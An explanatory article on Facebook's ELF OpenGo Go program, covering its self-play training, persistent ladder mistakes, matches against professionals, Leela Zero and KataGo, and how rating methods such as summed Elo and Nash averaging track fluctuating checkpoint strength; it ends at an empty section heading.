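# Ladder mistakes and fluctuating strength in the training of ELF OpenGo

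## What ELF OpenGo is and how it was trained

ELF OpenGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than the best human professionals. Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, released it in May 2018. It is an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two closely related DeepMind systems that learned Go from only the rules and games against themselves. Facebook's team later trained a new network from scratch, saved about 1,500 copies of it during training, and published them with the training games.

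Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) described that second training run in *ELF OpenGo* and reported two oddities. The program kept misplaying ladders, capturing sequences that beginners learn early, long after it had become very strong. Its strength also rose and fell from one saved copy to the next. Both findings matter for how far one can trust a program that wins almost every game it plays.

### Capture and ladders

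In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and stones never move. An empty point directly next to a stone along a line is a liberty. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row or one resigns. Under the Chinese rules that ELF OpenGo uses, each side scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. White also receives komi, a bonus for moving second, which is usually 7.5 points so that the game can't end in a tie.

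In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones. In the diagram, X marks Black's stones and O marks a White stone at C3 with two liberties left, D3 and C4. The numbers give the order of play, with Black playing the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones.

```
7   .   .   .   .  11  14  15
6   .   .   .   7  10  12  13
5   .   .   3   6   8   9   .
4   .   X   2   4   5   .   .
3   .   X   O   1   .   .   .
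2   .   .   X   .   .   .   .
1   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
    A   B   C   D   E   F   G
```

Black's move at D3 leaves the White stone with one liberty. White extends to C4 and now has two, C5 and D4. Black plays C5, White extends to D4, Black plays E4, and the pattern continues diagonally until it reaches the edge. When White plays 14 at F7, the group has only one liberty, at G7, and Black captures all eight stones by playing there.

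If White already has an extra stone at F6 when the chase starts, that stone is a ladder breaker. Moves 1 to 9 go as before, but White's move 10 at E6 connects to the extra stone, and the group has three liberties (E7, F7 and G6). Black can't reduce three liberties to one with a single move, so White escapes, and Black's chasing stones are left scattered and open to attack.

The right choice at move 1 depends on a stone several lines away, which on a full-size board may sit in the opposite corner. Running from a ladder that works loses more stones with every step, while starting one that fails badly damages the attacker's surrounding position. People find ladders easy to read because nearly all the moves are forced. In a post on the retrained program, Facebook (2019) described looking 30 or more moves ahead as commonplace for human players.

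### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo are each built around a neural network, a large function whose numerical weights change during training. The network takes as input the current board, the previous seven positions and the colour to play, and it outputs a policy and a value. The policy, p, is a probability for each of 362 possible moves (361 intersections and the pass). The value, V, estimates who will win on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move.

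Training starts from random weights and repeats a cycle:

1. **Self-play.** The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead procedure that uses the policy and value to decide which lines of play to examine. Each pass of the search is a rollout, and ELF OpenGo makes 1,600 of them per move. The program then picks its move according to how many rollouts went through each candidate.
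2. **Storage.** The finished game goes into a replay buffer, along with its winner and the share of rollouts that each move received in every position. The buffer holds the latest 500,000 games, and new games push out the oldest.
3. **Update.** A separate machine draws a minibatch of 2,048 positions from the buffer, compares the network's outputs with the stored results, and shifts the weights to shrink the mismatch. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.
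4. **Replacement.** After every 1,000 minibatches the machine saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that moment, and the self-play machines switch to it.

The cycle works because the network plays better with search than alone. Training moves the network's predictions toward the choices that search found using 1,600 rollouts, so the next round of search starts from better predictions.

The mismatch in the update step is a single number, the loss:

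J(θ) = (V − z)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

θ stands for all the weights of the network. The result of the game, z, is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so the first term is the squared error of the value. The second term compares π, the search's share of rollouts for each move, with p, the network's own probabilities for the same moves. The expression πᵀ log p multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability and adds up the products. For example, if the search used 70% of its rollouts on a move to which the network gave only 10%, that move alone would add 1.61 to the loss, compared with 0.25 if the network had given it 70%. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in ELF OpenGo. This term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting, or fitting the particular games in the buffer too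 closely.

Every position from the loser's side of a game has the same z of −1, whether the move played there was sound or a blunder that lost the game. The search shares in π give more detailed information about individual moves, but only those the search examined.

Which moves it examines depends on a selection rule. A rollout starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves already explored. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

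U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier rollouts found beyond move a. P(s, a) is the policy's probability for that move, N(s, a) is the number of rollouts that have taken it, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total over all moves b from position s. The constant c_puct controls how much the search explores, with a higher setting sending more rollouts to moves with few visits. When the program reaches a position outside the tree, it evaluates the position once with the network, adds it to the tree, and averages the new value into Q for every move along the path.

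In a position with 100 rollouts and c_puct at 1.5, ELF OpenGo's setting, a favoured move with a probability of 0.50 and 60 rollouts has U = 0.12. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 has U = 0.15, so if the two have equal Q, the search tries the unlikely move next. If the untried move's probability were 0.001 instead, its U would be 0.015, and the search might not try it for a long time.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in how they choose the network that generates self-play games. In AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), removed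 this test. It updated one network continually and used the latest weights for self-play, whether or not they were stronger. ELF OpenGo's main run follows AlphaZero in this respect. Removing the test saves a lot of waiting, but it also means that a checkpoint weaker than its predecessor still generates training games.

To compare players, researchers turn win rates into Elo ratings. If a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, then

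P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

A 200-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues print the formula with the natural exponential instead of the power of ten, which would give only 62%. This looks like a slip, because they also say that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, which fits the power of ten. In their ratings, search raised the larger AlphaGo Zero network from 3,055, when it simply played its most probable move, to 5,185.

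### Why Facebook rebuilt a published system

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's methods and results but not its code or trained network. The announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), linked to the paper and a set of the system's games. A slide in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* (Tian, Zitnick and colleagues) summarizes the situation as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". Someone who suspected a weakness in AlphaGo Zero could study the published games but couldn't test the program on a position of their choice.

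The papers also left out settings needed for a faithful copy. Tian and colleagues found no figure in either system's description for c_puct or for the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that keeps parallel search threads from exploring the same line. They also found no replay buffer size for AlphaZero. After the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero always plays the move with the most rollouts, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the training target π changes in the same way. Facebook's team used each move's share of the rollouts as the target throughout the game. In December 2018, seven months after Facebook first released its code, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, which refers readers to a supplement for pseudocode.

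The other obstacle was the amount of computation required. Tian and colleagues estimate in their slides that a single GPU, the graphics processor on which most neural networks run, would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

### The main run

The network in the main run has 20 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every point of the board. DeepMind had used the same design for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

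Facebook's team trained ELF OpenGo in three stages of 500,000 minibatches each, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, stopping and restarting between stages. The total was 1.5 million minibatches, or about 3 billion positions. A single machine with 8 GPUs did the training while 2,000 GPUs played about 20 million games of self-play. The run took 16 days, which comes to about 88 years of GPU time for self-play alone. Tian and colleagues report that the program reached superhuman strength on day 9.

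The table follows their comparison with DeepMind's two systems. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c_puct | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | not given | not given | 1.0 |
| Rollouts per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Learning rates | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0.02, 0.002, 0.0002 | 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 |
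| Replay buffer (games) | 500,000 | not given | 500,000 |
| Positions per minibatch | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Self-play hardware | not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Training hardware | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Gate for new checkpoints | 55% win rate | none | none |
| Self-play games per minibatch | about 7 | about 30 | about 13 |

DeepMind's two accounts of the training in the AlphaZero column differ. Silver and colleagues give 64 training TPUs and 34 hours for Go in their 2017 preprint, but 16 TPUs and 13 days in the journal version. Tian and colleagues write that AlphaZero took eight hours to match the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In the preprint, the eight-hour mark refers to a much weaker opponent, AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and later lost 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero's advantage in speed was therefore smaller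 than the ELF OpenGo paper suggests.

The last row of the table shows why Facebook's team used 2,000 GPUs to generate games but only one machine for training. When the supply of games fell well below ten per minibatch, training suffered, probably from overfitting. More training machines would have used up games faster than the GPUs could replace them.

A self-play game took around an hour on the GPUs, while a new checkpoint arrived every 10 to 15 minutes. Machines switched to the new network in the middle of a game, so one network might play the opening and a later one the endgame. Tian and colleagues tested the effect of this switching and judged it mild. The buffer usually held games from more than 25 checkpoints.

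### The prototype of 2018 and the network of 2019

The name ELF OpenGo covers two separately trained networks, whose results are easy to confuse. The prototype model, from April 2018, has 20 blocks of 224 filters and beat four leading professionals by 20 games to 0. Its training combined the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures. The team changed the code during training, so nobody, including Facebook, can reproduce the run.

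The final model is the main run's checkpoint at 1.29 million minibatches. The team chose it over the last checkpoint by playing checkpoints against each other. It didn't play in the match against the professionals. Tian and colleagues hypothesize that it is superhuman because it beats the prototype, which beat the professionals. That inference is reasonable, though the final model's margin over the prototype is modest and not entirely clear. Tian and colleagues put it at about 150 Elo points, which would mean winning 70% of games, while Facebook reported a 60% win rate, which corresponds to about 70 points.

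PyTorch's download page, *Releases*, lists the networks by version number. Version 0 is the prototype, version 1 is the prototype after about 250,000 more minibatches of training, and version 2 is the new 256-filter network. A weaker pre-release set of weights played the first two games in the prototype's record against professionals.

### What Facebook released, and what is left of it

The first release came on 2 May 2018, when Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, published the code and a trained model under the BSD licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify them. A larger release followed in February 2019, announced in Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019). It included all 20 million self-play games, a Windows version of the program, and 1,500 intermediate models, one for every 1,000 minibatches of the main run.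 A folder of test positions in the code repository is the useful item for studying ladders. Facebook (2018) counts just over 100 positions, and the 2019 paper gives the number as 100.

Most of this still seems to be available in 2026, but nobody maintains the code. The owner archived the repository on 11 December 2020, making it read-only, according to the notice on PyTorch's *Issues* page. People can still copy the code, but getting it to run may take work. Facebook described it as "early research code" and supported only Ubuntu 18.04 with Python 3.7 and CUDA 10.0, all now old.

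Meta hasn't taken the project down. Its tool page, Meta's *ELF*, was still online in June 2026 and still gave the record against professionals as 14 to 0, the score before the last six games. Meta's research site lists the 2019 paper with its authors in a different order, as Ma, Pinkerton and colleagues, *ELF OpenGo*, and in July 2026 the abstract there still described the code, models and games as public. The textbook *Learning to Play* (October 2026) also points readers to the GitHub repository. Some download links for the 20 million games may no longer work.

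The final network is less at risk than the rest because it doesn't depend on Facebook's software. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the rival program KataGo, ELF OpenGo's networks are interchangeable with those of Leela Zero, a volunteer-built reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and version 2 runs in Leela Zero's engine.

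## Games against professionals and other programs

The claim that ELF OpenGo is superhuman rests mainly on 20 games that the prototype model played against four Korean professionals in 2018. Tian and colleagues give the players' world ranks at the time as 3rd (Kim Ji-seok), 5th (Shin Jin-seo), 23rd (Park Yeonghun) and 30th (Choi Cheolhan). Each played five games and lost them all.

The conditions favoured the humans. The program ran on a single GPU and took about 50 seconds per move, enough for roughly 80,000 rollouts, and it didn't search during the opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and promised them significantly more if they won.

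The record is slightly weaker than it looks. In the first two games, which used the pre-release weights, the program made only 20,000 rollouts per move, according to PyTorch's release notes. That leaves 18 games played by the prototype at full strength. The program won the first 14 games by resignation, but Facebook published only 12 because the players asked it to withhold two. Those 14 games also took place before Facebook released the program, so the professionals had no copy to study for weaknesses.

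ELF OpenGo made 80,000 rollouts per move against the professionals, compared with 1,600 in training and in most of the 2019 paper's tests. The match is therefore evidence of how strong the network is when combined with a very long search. In their slides, Tian and colleagues list a 27–0 record against Taiwanese professionals at 2,000 rollouts per move, which suggests that a short search is enough to beat professionals. However, they don't name those players or describe the conditions.

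### Sudden drops in the predicted value

ELF OpenGo recorded its value estimate after every move. A value of V corresponds to a predicted win chance of (V + 1)/2, so 0.6 means 80% and a value below zero means less than 50%. Tian and colleagues plotted these values for eight of the games, two per professional, and the curves contain sudden drops. They attribute the drops to weaknesses in the program, and name ladders as an example.

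If the program's value estimates were perfect, a good move by the opponent could never lower them, because they would already be based on the best reply. A drop therefore means the program has just made a mistake or had overrated its position earlier. Running from a ladder that works can cause both. At first the capture is so many moves away that few rollouts reach it, so the value stays high. A few moves later the search finds the capture and the value falls.

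ELF OpenGo seems to have made a ladder mistake in game 4 of the published games. Uberdude, a British amateur ranked 4 dan, describes the game in a May 2018 forum thread, *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. The program tried to run from a ladder and lost two stones. Its value swung widely and then showed it behind, but the professional was soon behind again. Uberdude considers whether the program sacrificed the stones on purpose, to make a later ladder breaker more effective. He finds this unlikely given how much it lost and how widely its value swung, and I see no reason in his account to disagree.

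The professionals lost anyway because these errors were too small and too rare to decide a game. The program lost points when two stones were captured, but it usually had a large lead by then and outplayed its opponent in the hundred or more moves that remained. In the same thread, jokkebk, an amateur ranked 1 kyu, reviewed half of the published games and found that, by ELF OpenGo's own values, the professional had nearly lost most of them after 30 to 50 moves. Leela Zero's estimates for one game were less extreme, though jokkebk still put the professionals' usual chances at around 25% by move 50. Tian and colleagues add in their slides that the program remains strong despite its trouble with ladders because it "plays alternative moves to avoid these situations".

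ELF OpenGo had weaknesses other than ladders. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude reviewed another of the games by running the prototype's weights in Leela Zero's engine. Both the original program and this converted version overlooked a monkey jump, a long slide along the edge of the board, that would have killed a group. The converted version also missed a good move that ELF OpenGo had played in the match. When Uberdude repeated the search six times with 80,000 rollouts, it chose the move every time, but one run settled on the move only after 35,000 rollouts, so a shorter search can miss it.

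### Matches against Leela Zero

Facebook first announced a 200–0 score against Leela Zero. The Leela Zero team then pointed out a problem with the match, and Facebook found that its setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. Tian and Zitnick reported in a correction the next day that the score was 198–2 when both sides had 50 seconds per move. The 200–0 score still appeared in research papers, such as *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*.

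The 2019 paper gives the result of a larger match, 980 wins and 18 losses. Facebook had planned 1,000 games, but two hung while Leela Zero was adjusting to the GPU. A win rate of 98.2% corresponds to a lead of about 700 Elo points. Because there were only 18 losses, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 610 to 790 points.

The opponent was a Leela Zero network from 25 April 2018 with 15 blocks of 192 filters, smaller than the prototype. Uberdude thought it was probably the strongest free program at the time, but ranked it below AlphaGo and Tencent's FineArt, which were not public. He also traced one of Leela Zero's wins to a ladder that ELF OpenGo misread.

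Leela Zero caught up within a year, helped by training games that its volunteers generated with ELF OpenGo's networks. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum thread from February 2019, a contributor reports that the final model lost 34–60 to Leela Zero's network number 204. Both sides had the same number of rollouts, which favoured Leela Zero because its 40-block network probably needed more than twice as much time for them. With equal time, an updated version of the prototype beat Leela Zero's older network number 184 by 14 games to 6, according to *LZ's progression*.

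According to that thread, ELF OpenGo's score after 50 games of a match tends to look worse than its score after all 400, because its losses finish first. Leela Zero's volunteers play the games in parallel, and ELF OpenGo resigns early when it blunders a ladder.

### KataGo's wins over ELF OpenGo

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo in 2019 after training with about one-fiftieth of the computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports three matches of 400 games. Both programs ran on the same type of GPU, and ELF OpenGo ran in its own engine. The margins in the table are two standard deviations.

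| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Win rate | KataGo's lead in Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 rollouts per move for both | 239 of 400 | 59.8% | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds per move | 246 of 400 | 61.5% | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move, larger batches for ELF OpenGo | 254 of 400 | 63.5% | 96 ± 37 |

All three margins exclude zero, so KataGo was very likely stronger under each set of conditions. The margins overlap too much to show whether its lead depended on the conditions.

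These scores describe the programs of 2018 and 2019. KataGo has improved greatly since then and is the leading open Go program in 2026. Volunteers contribute the computing power for its training, and its developers released version 1.18.1 in August 2026.

### What 20 wins in 20 games can establish

If the prototype had the same chance p of winning each game against the professionals, and the games were independent, the probability of 20 wins in a row would be p²⁰.

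| True win rate | Chance of winning all 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 86% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the match results rule out a true win rate below 86%, which corresponds to a lead of about 317 Elo points. Leaving out the two games played with the weaker weights lowers the bound to 85%. The slides rate the four professionals between 3,466 and 3,590, so even at the lower bound, the prototype's lead is larger than the 124-point gap between the strongest and weakest of them. This is strong evidence that the prototype was better than these players under these conditions.

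The evidence is much weaker for any single opponent. Five wins out of five only rule out a win rate below 55%, and an equally strong player would lose five games in a row once in 32 attempts. Concluding that the prototype was far stronger than Shin Jin-seo requires treating the four professionals as similar. The match also can't distinguish a program that wins 95% of its games from one that wins 99.9%, although the first would lose fifty times as often.

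### From the prototype to the final model

The match can't show that the published method produces a superhuman program, because nobody can repeat the prototype's training. That claim is inferred from the final model's wins over the prototype.

The inference assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Elo ratings make the same assumption, which sometimes fails for Go programs. In *CGOS source on github*, a mailing-list discussion started by Yamashita (2021), several developers described such failures on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. Rémi Coulom, the developer of CrazyStone, reconnected a version with the same network and hardware as one from three years earlier. Its rating was about 450 points lower, apparently because the mix of opponents had changed.

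Coulom also found that a version of CrazyStone making only 15 rollouts per move had twice beaten a late Leela Zero network, both times through nearly the same ladder in the opening. David Wu, KataGo's developer, agreed that ladders can make rating differences inconsistent. If one program reads ladders well and another doesn't, their results against a third program may not predict their results against each other.

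The inference is still probably right for ELF OpenGo, because the final model has a slightly larger network than the prototype and learned by a similar method, but there is no direct test of it against professionals. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude also tried the ladder position from game 4 on newer weights. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo still favored running from the ladder, while the final model rejected the move after a few thousand rollouts, though he thought it might still choose it at around 1,600. A single position is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that retraining had made the program easier for a professional to beat.

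### Why match records miss rare positions

A program might lose every game in which a certain kind of position appears. If the position appears in 1% of games, a 20-game match has an 82% chance of not containing it. A 998-game match would contain it about ten times, but the score would show only about ten more losses, and someone would have to study the games to find the common cause. If the position appears once in 10,000 games, even the longer match has a 90% chance of not containing it.

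How often a position appears also depends on the opponent. A professional meeting the program for the first time tries to play good Go, and the program tends to avoid ladders, but an opponent who knows the weakness can steer the game toward it. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a program built to exploit such a weakness won 3.5% of its games against the final model at 80,000 rollouts. An opponent with that win rate would lose all of 20 games about half the time.

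Long matches between programs provide less evidence of strength than the same number of independent games would, because programs repeat themselves. Wu gives the example of the flying dagger, an extremely complicated opening sequence in one corner. He estimates that as many as 30% of games may enter it in some pairings, including one between a KataGo network and ELF OpenGo, and one side may repeatedly fall into the same trap. Error margins like those in the KataGo table are calculated as if every game were independent, so repeated openings would make them too narrow.

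Wu suggested starting games from a large sample of positions taken from professional games at around move 20, and playing each position twice with the colours switched. He expected this to reduce the problem with opening traps but not the one with ladders.

He also guessed that ladder mistakes might weaken programs like ELF OpenGo by roughly 20 to 50 Elo points when they use tens of thousands of rollouts per move. With that many rollouts, they usually read a ladder correctly once it is on the board, and the remaining errors occur deeper in the search. A 50-point drop would lower a 95% win rate to about 93%, a difference far too small to detect in 20 games.

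## How strength rose and fell between checkpoints

The match against professionals measured the strength of only one network. To follow strength through the main run, Tian and colleagues at Facebook had to compare checkpoints with each other and with older ELF OpenGo networks. They used three measures, which partly disagree: a running total of Elo gains from one checkpoint to the next, Nash averaging, and win rates against three fixed opponents.

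The training loss can't replace such matches. In the main run, the value part of the loss stayed roughly constant after an early dip, while the program kept getting stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style chess program that at first used the loss to decide when a larger network should replace a smaller one. The larger network had trained longer on the same games and had a lower loss, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker.

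### Adding up the gains

Tian and colleagues call their first measure selfplay Elo. Each checkpoint in a regularly spaced series plays only the one before it. If the newer network wins a share p of the games, its rating is

R_new = R_old + 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

This is the Elo formula solved for the rating difference. A 60% win rate adds 70 points, an even score adds nothing, and a 40% win rate subtracts 70. Each rating is therefore the sum of all the gains and losses so far.

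A summed rating can rise without any improvement. Suppose that network A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and that training produces C, then B, then A, then C again. Each new network beats its predecessor and gains 400 · log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. After three steps, C's rating is 442 points higher than at the start. A lead of that size should mean winning 93% of games, but C would average only 50% against a copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate wouldn't stop this cycle, because each new network beats its predecessor 70% of the time.

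The total also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Tian and colleagues calculated it with checkpoints every 25,000 minibatches and again with checkpoints every 50,000, and the closer spacing gave higher ratings. They attribute this to the nonlinear form of the Elo formula. But if Elo described the networks perfectly, the spacing wouldn't matter, because two successive gains of 100 points would match the 200-point difference found in a direct match between the first and last networks.

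Lopsided matches early in training probably account for part of the difference. When a network wins every game, the formula gives an infinite gain, so the calculation needs a cap. Two capped gains then add up to twice as much as one. The paper doesn't explain how the team handled such scores.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging as a rating that handles cycles and doesn't depend on how many similar players take part. It starts from a full tournament in which every network plays every other. The method converts the share of games p_ij that network i wins against network j into log-odds:

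a_ij = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

The log-odds are zero for an even match, positive if i wins more often and negative if j does.

The next step is an imaginary game between two people. Each picks a network, or a mixture that assigns a probability to each network, and the payoff is the average log-odds of one person's choice beating the other's. At least one mixture has no losing match-up on average, whatever the other person picks. This is a Nash equilibrium. If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its probability most evenly. A network's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture,

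n_i = Σ_j q_j · a_ij

where q_j is the probability of network j in the mixture.

In the cycle of A, B and C, a 70% win rate gives log-odds of 0.85.

| Network | Against A | Against B | Against C | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 |
| C | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The only mixture that doesn't lose to any of the three networks uses each one a third of the time. Each network's good and bad match-ups cancel out, so all three are rated zero.

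An ordinary Elo rating fitted to all the games would also rate A, B and C equally. The false gains in summed Elo come from using only consecutive matches. Fitted Elo has a different weakness because it depends on which players enter the tournament. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with the same kind of cycle but 90% win rates. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's Elo and raises B's by 63 points each, because A now faces two opponents that usually beat it and B faces two that it usually beats. In Nash averaging, the two copies share C's third of the mixture and no rating changes.

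*Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery and extension of maximal lotteries, an older method from voting theory. Clone invariance is useful for a training run because neighbouring checkpoints can be nearly identical.

If the networks can be ranked by strength without cycles, the mixture contains only the strongest one, and each network's rating is its log-odds of beating that one. A rating of −1 then means winning 27% of games against the best network, and −3 means winning 5%. No network can score above zero, and every network in the mixture scores zero. Nash averaging is therefore better at finding weak checkpoints than at ranking the best ones.

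Small changes in results can also make Nash ratings jump. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, converted here to win rates, A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If A wins 49.5% of its games against C, the three form a cycle and B's rating is 0. If A wins 50.5%, the Nash mixture consists only of A and B's rating falls to −1.5, a drop equivalent to about 260 Elo points, even though B's results have hardly changed. A few hundred games are too few to reliably distinguish 49.5% from 50.5%.

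### Three fixed opponents

For the third measure, checkpoints from the main run played three networks from the prototype's training. Tian and colleagues describe prototype-α as roughly as strong as an advanced amateur and prototype-β as roughly as strong as a typical professional. The third opponent was the prototype model that beat the four Korean professionals. Because these opponents never change, a lower win rate means the new checkpoint is worse at beating that particular network or the drop is due to chance.

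A rating based on one opponent may not hold for others. Braun rated his final chess network in matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, and limited how many positions the engine could examine. With 100 rollouts per move, the network's rating was 2,328 based on one Stockfish setting and 2,456 based on a stronger one. With 100,000 rollouts, the two estimates differed by only 4 points. He lists several possible reasons, including chance, particular match-ups and errors in Stockfish's assumed ratings, but his matches don't show which are responsible.

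Equal swings on a plot of win rates can also represent very different changes in strength, because a percentage point corresponds to more Elo points near 0% and 100%. A fall from 50% to 45% is a loss of 35 Elo points, while a fall from 95% to 90% is a loss of 130.

### What happened during the main run

Summed Elo rose fairly steadily throughout training, but the Nash ratings show declines in skill, the clearest between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches. The team calculated these ratings from checkpoints 50,000 minibatches apart, so that stretch contains only three of the roughly 30 networks in the tournament. The decline happened during the first stage of training, when the learning rate stayed at 0.01, so a learning rate cut can't have caused it.

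Summed Elo did not show this decline. If the newer checkpoints had become weaker against everyone, they would also have lost to their predecessors, and summed Elo would have fallen. Unless those losses were masked by chance, the newer networks kept up with their predecessors but did worse against the networks in the Nash mixture. The networks in the mixture were probably strong checkpoints from late in the run, although the paper doesn't list them.

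The main run's results against the prototypes trended clearly upward. It matched the prototype after about 1 million minibatches and won about 60% of games against it by the end. It also improved against the two weaker opponents, so the trend doesn't depend on a single opponent. Tian and colleagues suggest that 250,000 minibatches at each learning rate, half of what they used, might have given similar strength.

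Around this trend, win rates swung widely between checkpoints, even against the weaker prototypes. The paper's text gives no figure for the size of the swings. Tian and colleagues were surprised that the swings didn't shrink when the learning rate fell. Ladder play temporarily got worse after each cut in the learning rate.

Their surprise makes sense because a network trained on a fixed set of examples usually settles down when the steps get smaller. Each minibatch is a random sample, so each update pushes the weights partly in a random direction, and smaller steps reduce this jitter. In self-play, the examples also change because each network generates games to train its successors, so smaller steps don't guarantee stability.

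The team also extended training to 2 million minibatches, lowering the learning rate to 0.00001. This brought little improvement, and training became unstable, with large swings. If large update steps were the main cause of the instability, one would expect the lower learning rate to make training more stable.

### Choosing the final model

Because strength fluctuated, the last checkpoint wasn't necessarily the best. The final model came from 1.29 million minibatches into the run, which isn't a multiple of 25,000, so the team seems to have examined more checkpoints than it used for its rating curves. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates or the rule for choosing among them.

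The final model's reported lead of 150 Elo points implies a 70% win rate against the prototype, but the win rate at the end of training was only about 60%. The team's choice of final model could explain the gap, though this is an inference. If real strength varied between checkpoints, the team may have picked one that beat the prototype 70% of the time from a part of the run where most won about 60%.

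Chance could produce the same gap. Suppose that 30 late checkpoints are equally strong, that each has a 60% chance of beating the prototype in any game, and that each plays 100 games against it. The highest of the 30 scores will average about 70% through luck alone. With 400 games each, it will average about 65%. In a second match, the apparent winner's expected score would be 60%.

The explanation depends on how the team obtained the 150-point figure, which the paper doesn't make clear. The figure is probably too high if it came from the games used to choose the checkpoint, but lucky selection can't have inflated it if the team measured it in new games afterward. The team may also have calculated it indirectly from a table of ratings, so it could differ from the result of a direct match with the prototype.

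Braun also chose a checkpoint near the strongest part of his training curve, but he then rated it in separate matches, so luck in the training measurements couldn't carry over to his final rating. The chosen network may still be stronger than a typical late checkpoint from the same run.

### How much could be match noise

If a checkpoint has a true win rate of p and plays n independent games, its measured win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table applies this formula to evenly matched networks. If two equally strong checkpoints played the same opponent, their scores would differ by more than the value in the last column only 5% of the time.

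| Games per match | Standard error of win rate | Standard error in Elo | Difference needed between two checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 35 | 14 percentage points, or 96 Elo |
| 400 | 2.5 percentage points | 17 | 7 percentage points, or 48 Elo |

The second row agrees with the margins of error in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* for KataGo's 400-game matches. Repeated openings would make the true errors larger, as in those matches.

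Tian and colleagues mention 400 games when describing AlphaGo Zero's gate, but they don't state how many games the checkpoints played against the prototypes or in the Nash tournament. The number matters because chance alone would make the win rates of two equally strong checkpoints differ by 10 percentage points or more about once in six comparisons with 100-game matches, but only about once in 200 with 400-game matches.

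Noise from short matches would explain why the swings didn't shrink after the learning rate fell, if it caused most of the variation. The standard error depends on the number of games and the win rate, not on the learning rate.

The swings against the weaker prototypes are harder to explain by match noise, which should shrink as the checkpoints come to dominate a weak opponent. At a true win rate of 95%, the standard error in a 100-game match is only 2.2 percentage points. Large late swings against prototype-α would point to real changes in strength, but the paper's description isn't precise enough to compare the swings with the expected noise.

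A better check would use each checkpoint's results against all three prototypes. Luck in one match doesn't affect the others, so a checkpoint that scores unusually badly against all three is probably weak. The paper plots all three sets of results but doesn't report whether the scores dip at the same checkpoints.

Noise could also help explain why summed Elo did not show the decline after 300,000 minibatches. A network 50 Elo points weaker than its predecessor still wins more than half the games in a 100-game match about 6% of the time. Errors also build up along the chain, so after 30 matches of 100 games the summed rating would have a standard error of at least 190 points, even if every match were close. That error is small compared with a total in the thousands, but large enough to distort the shape of the curve.

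### Too many similar games

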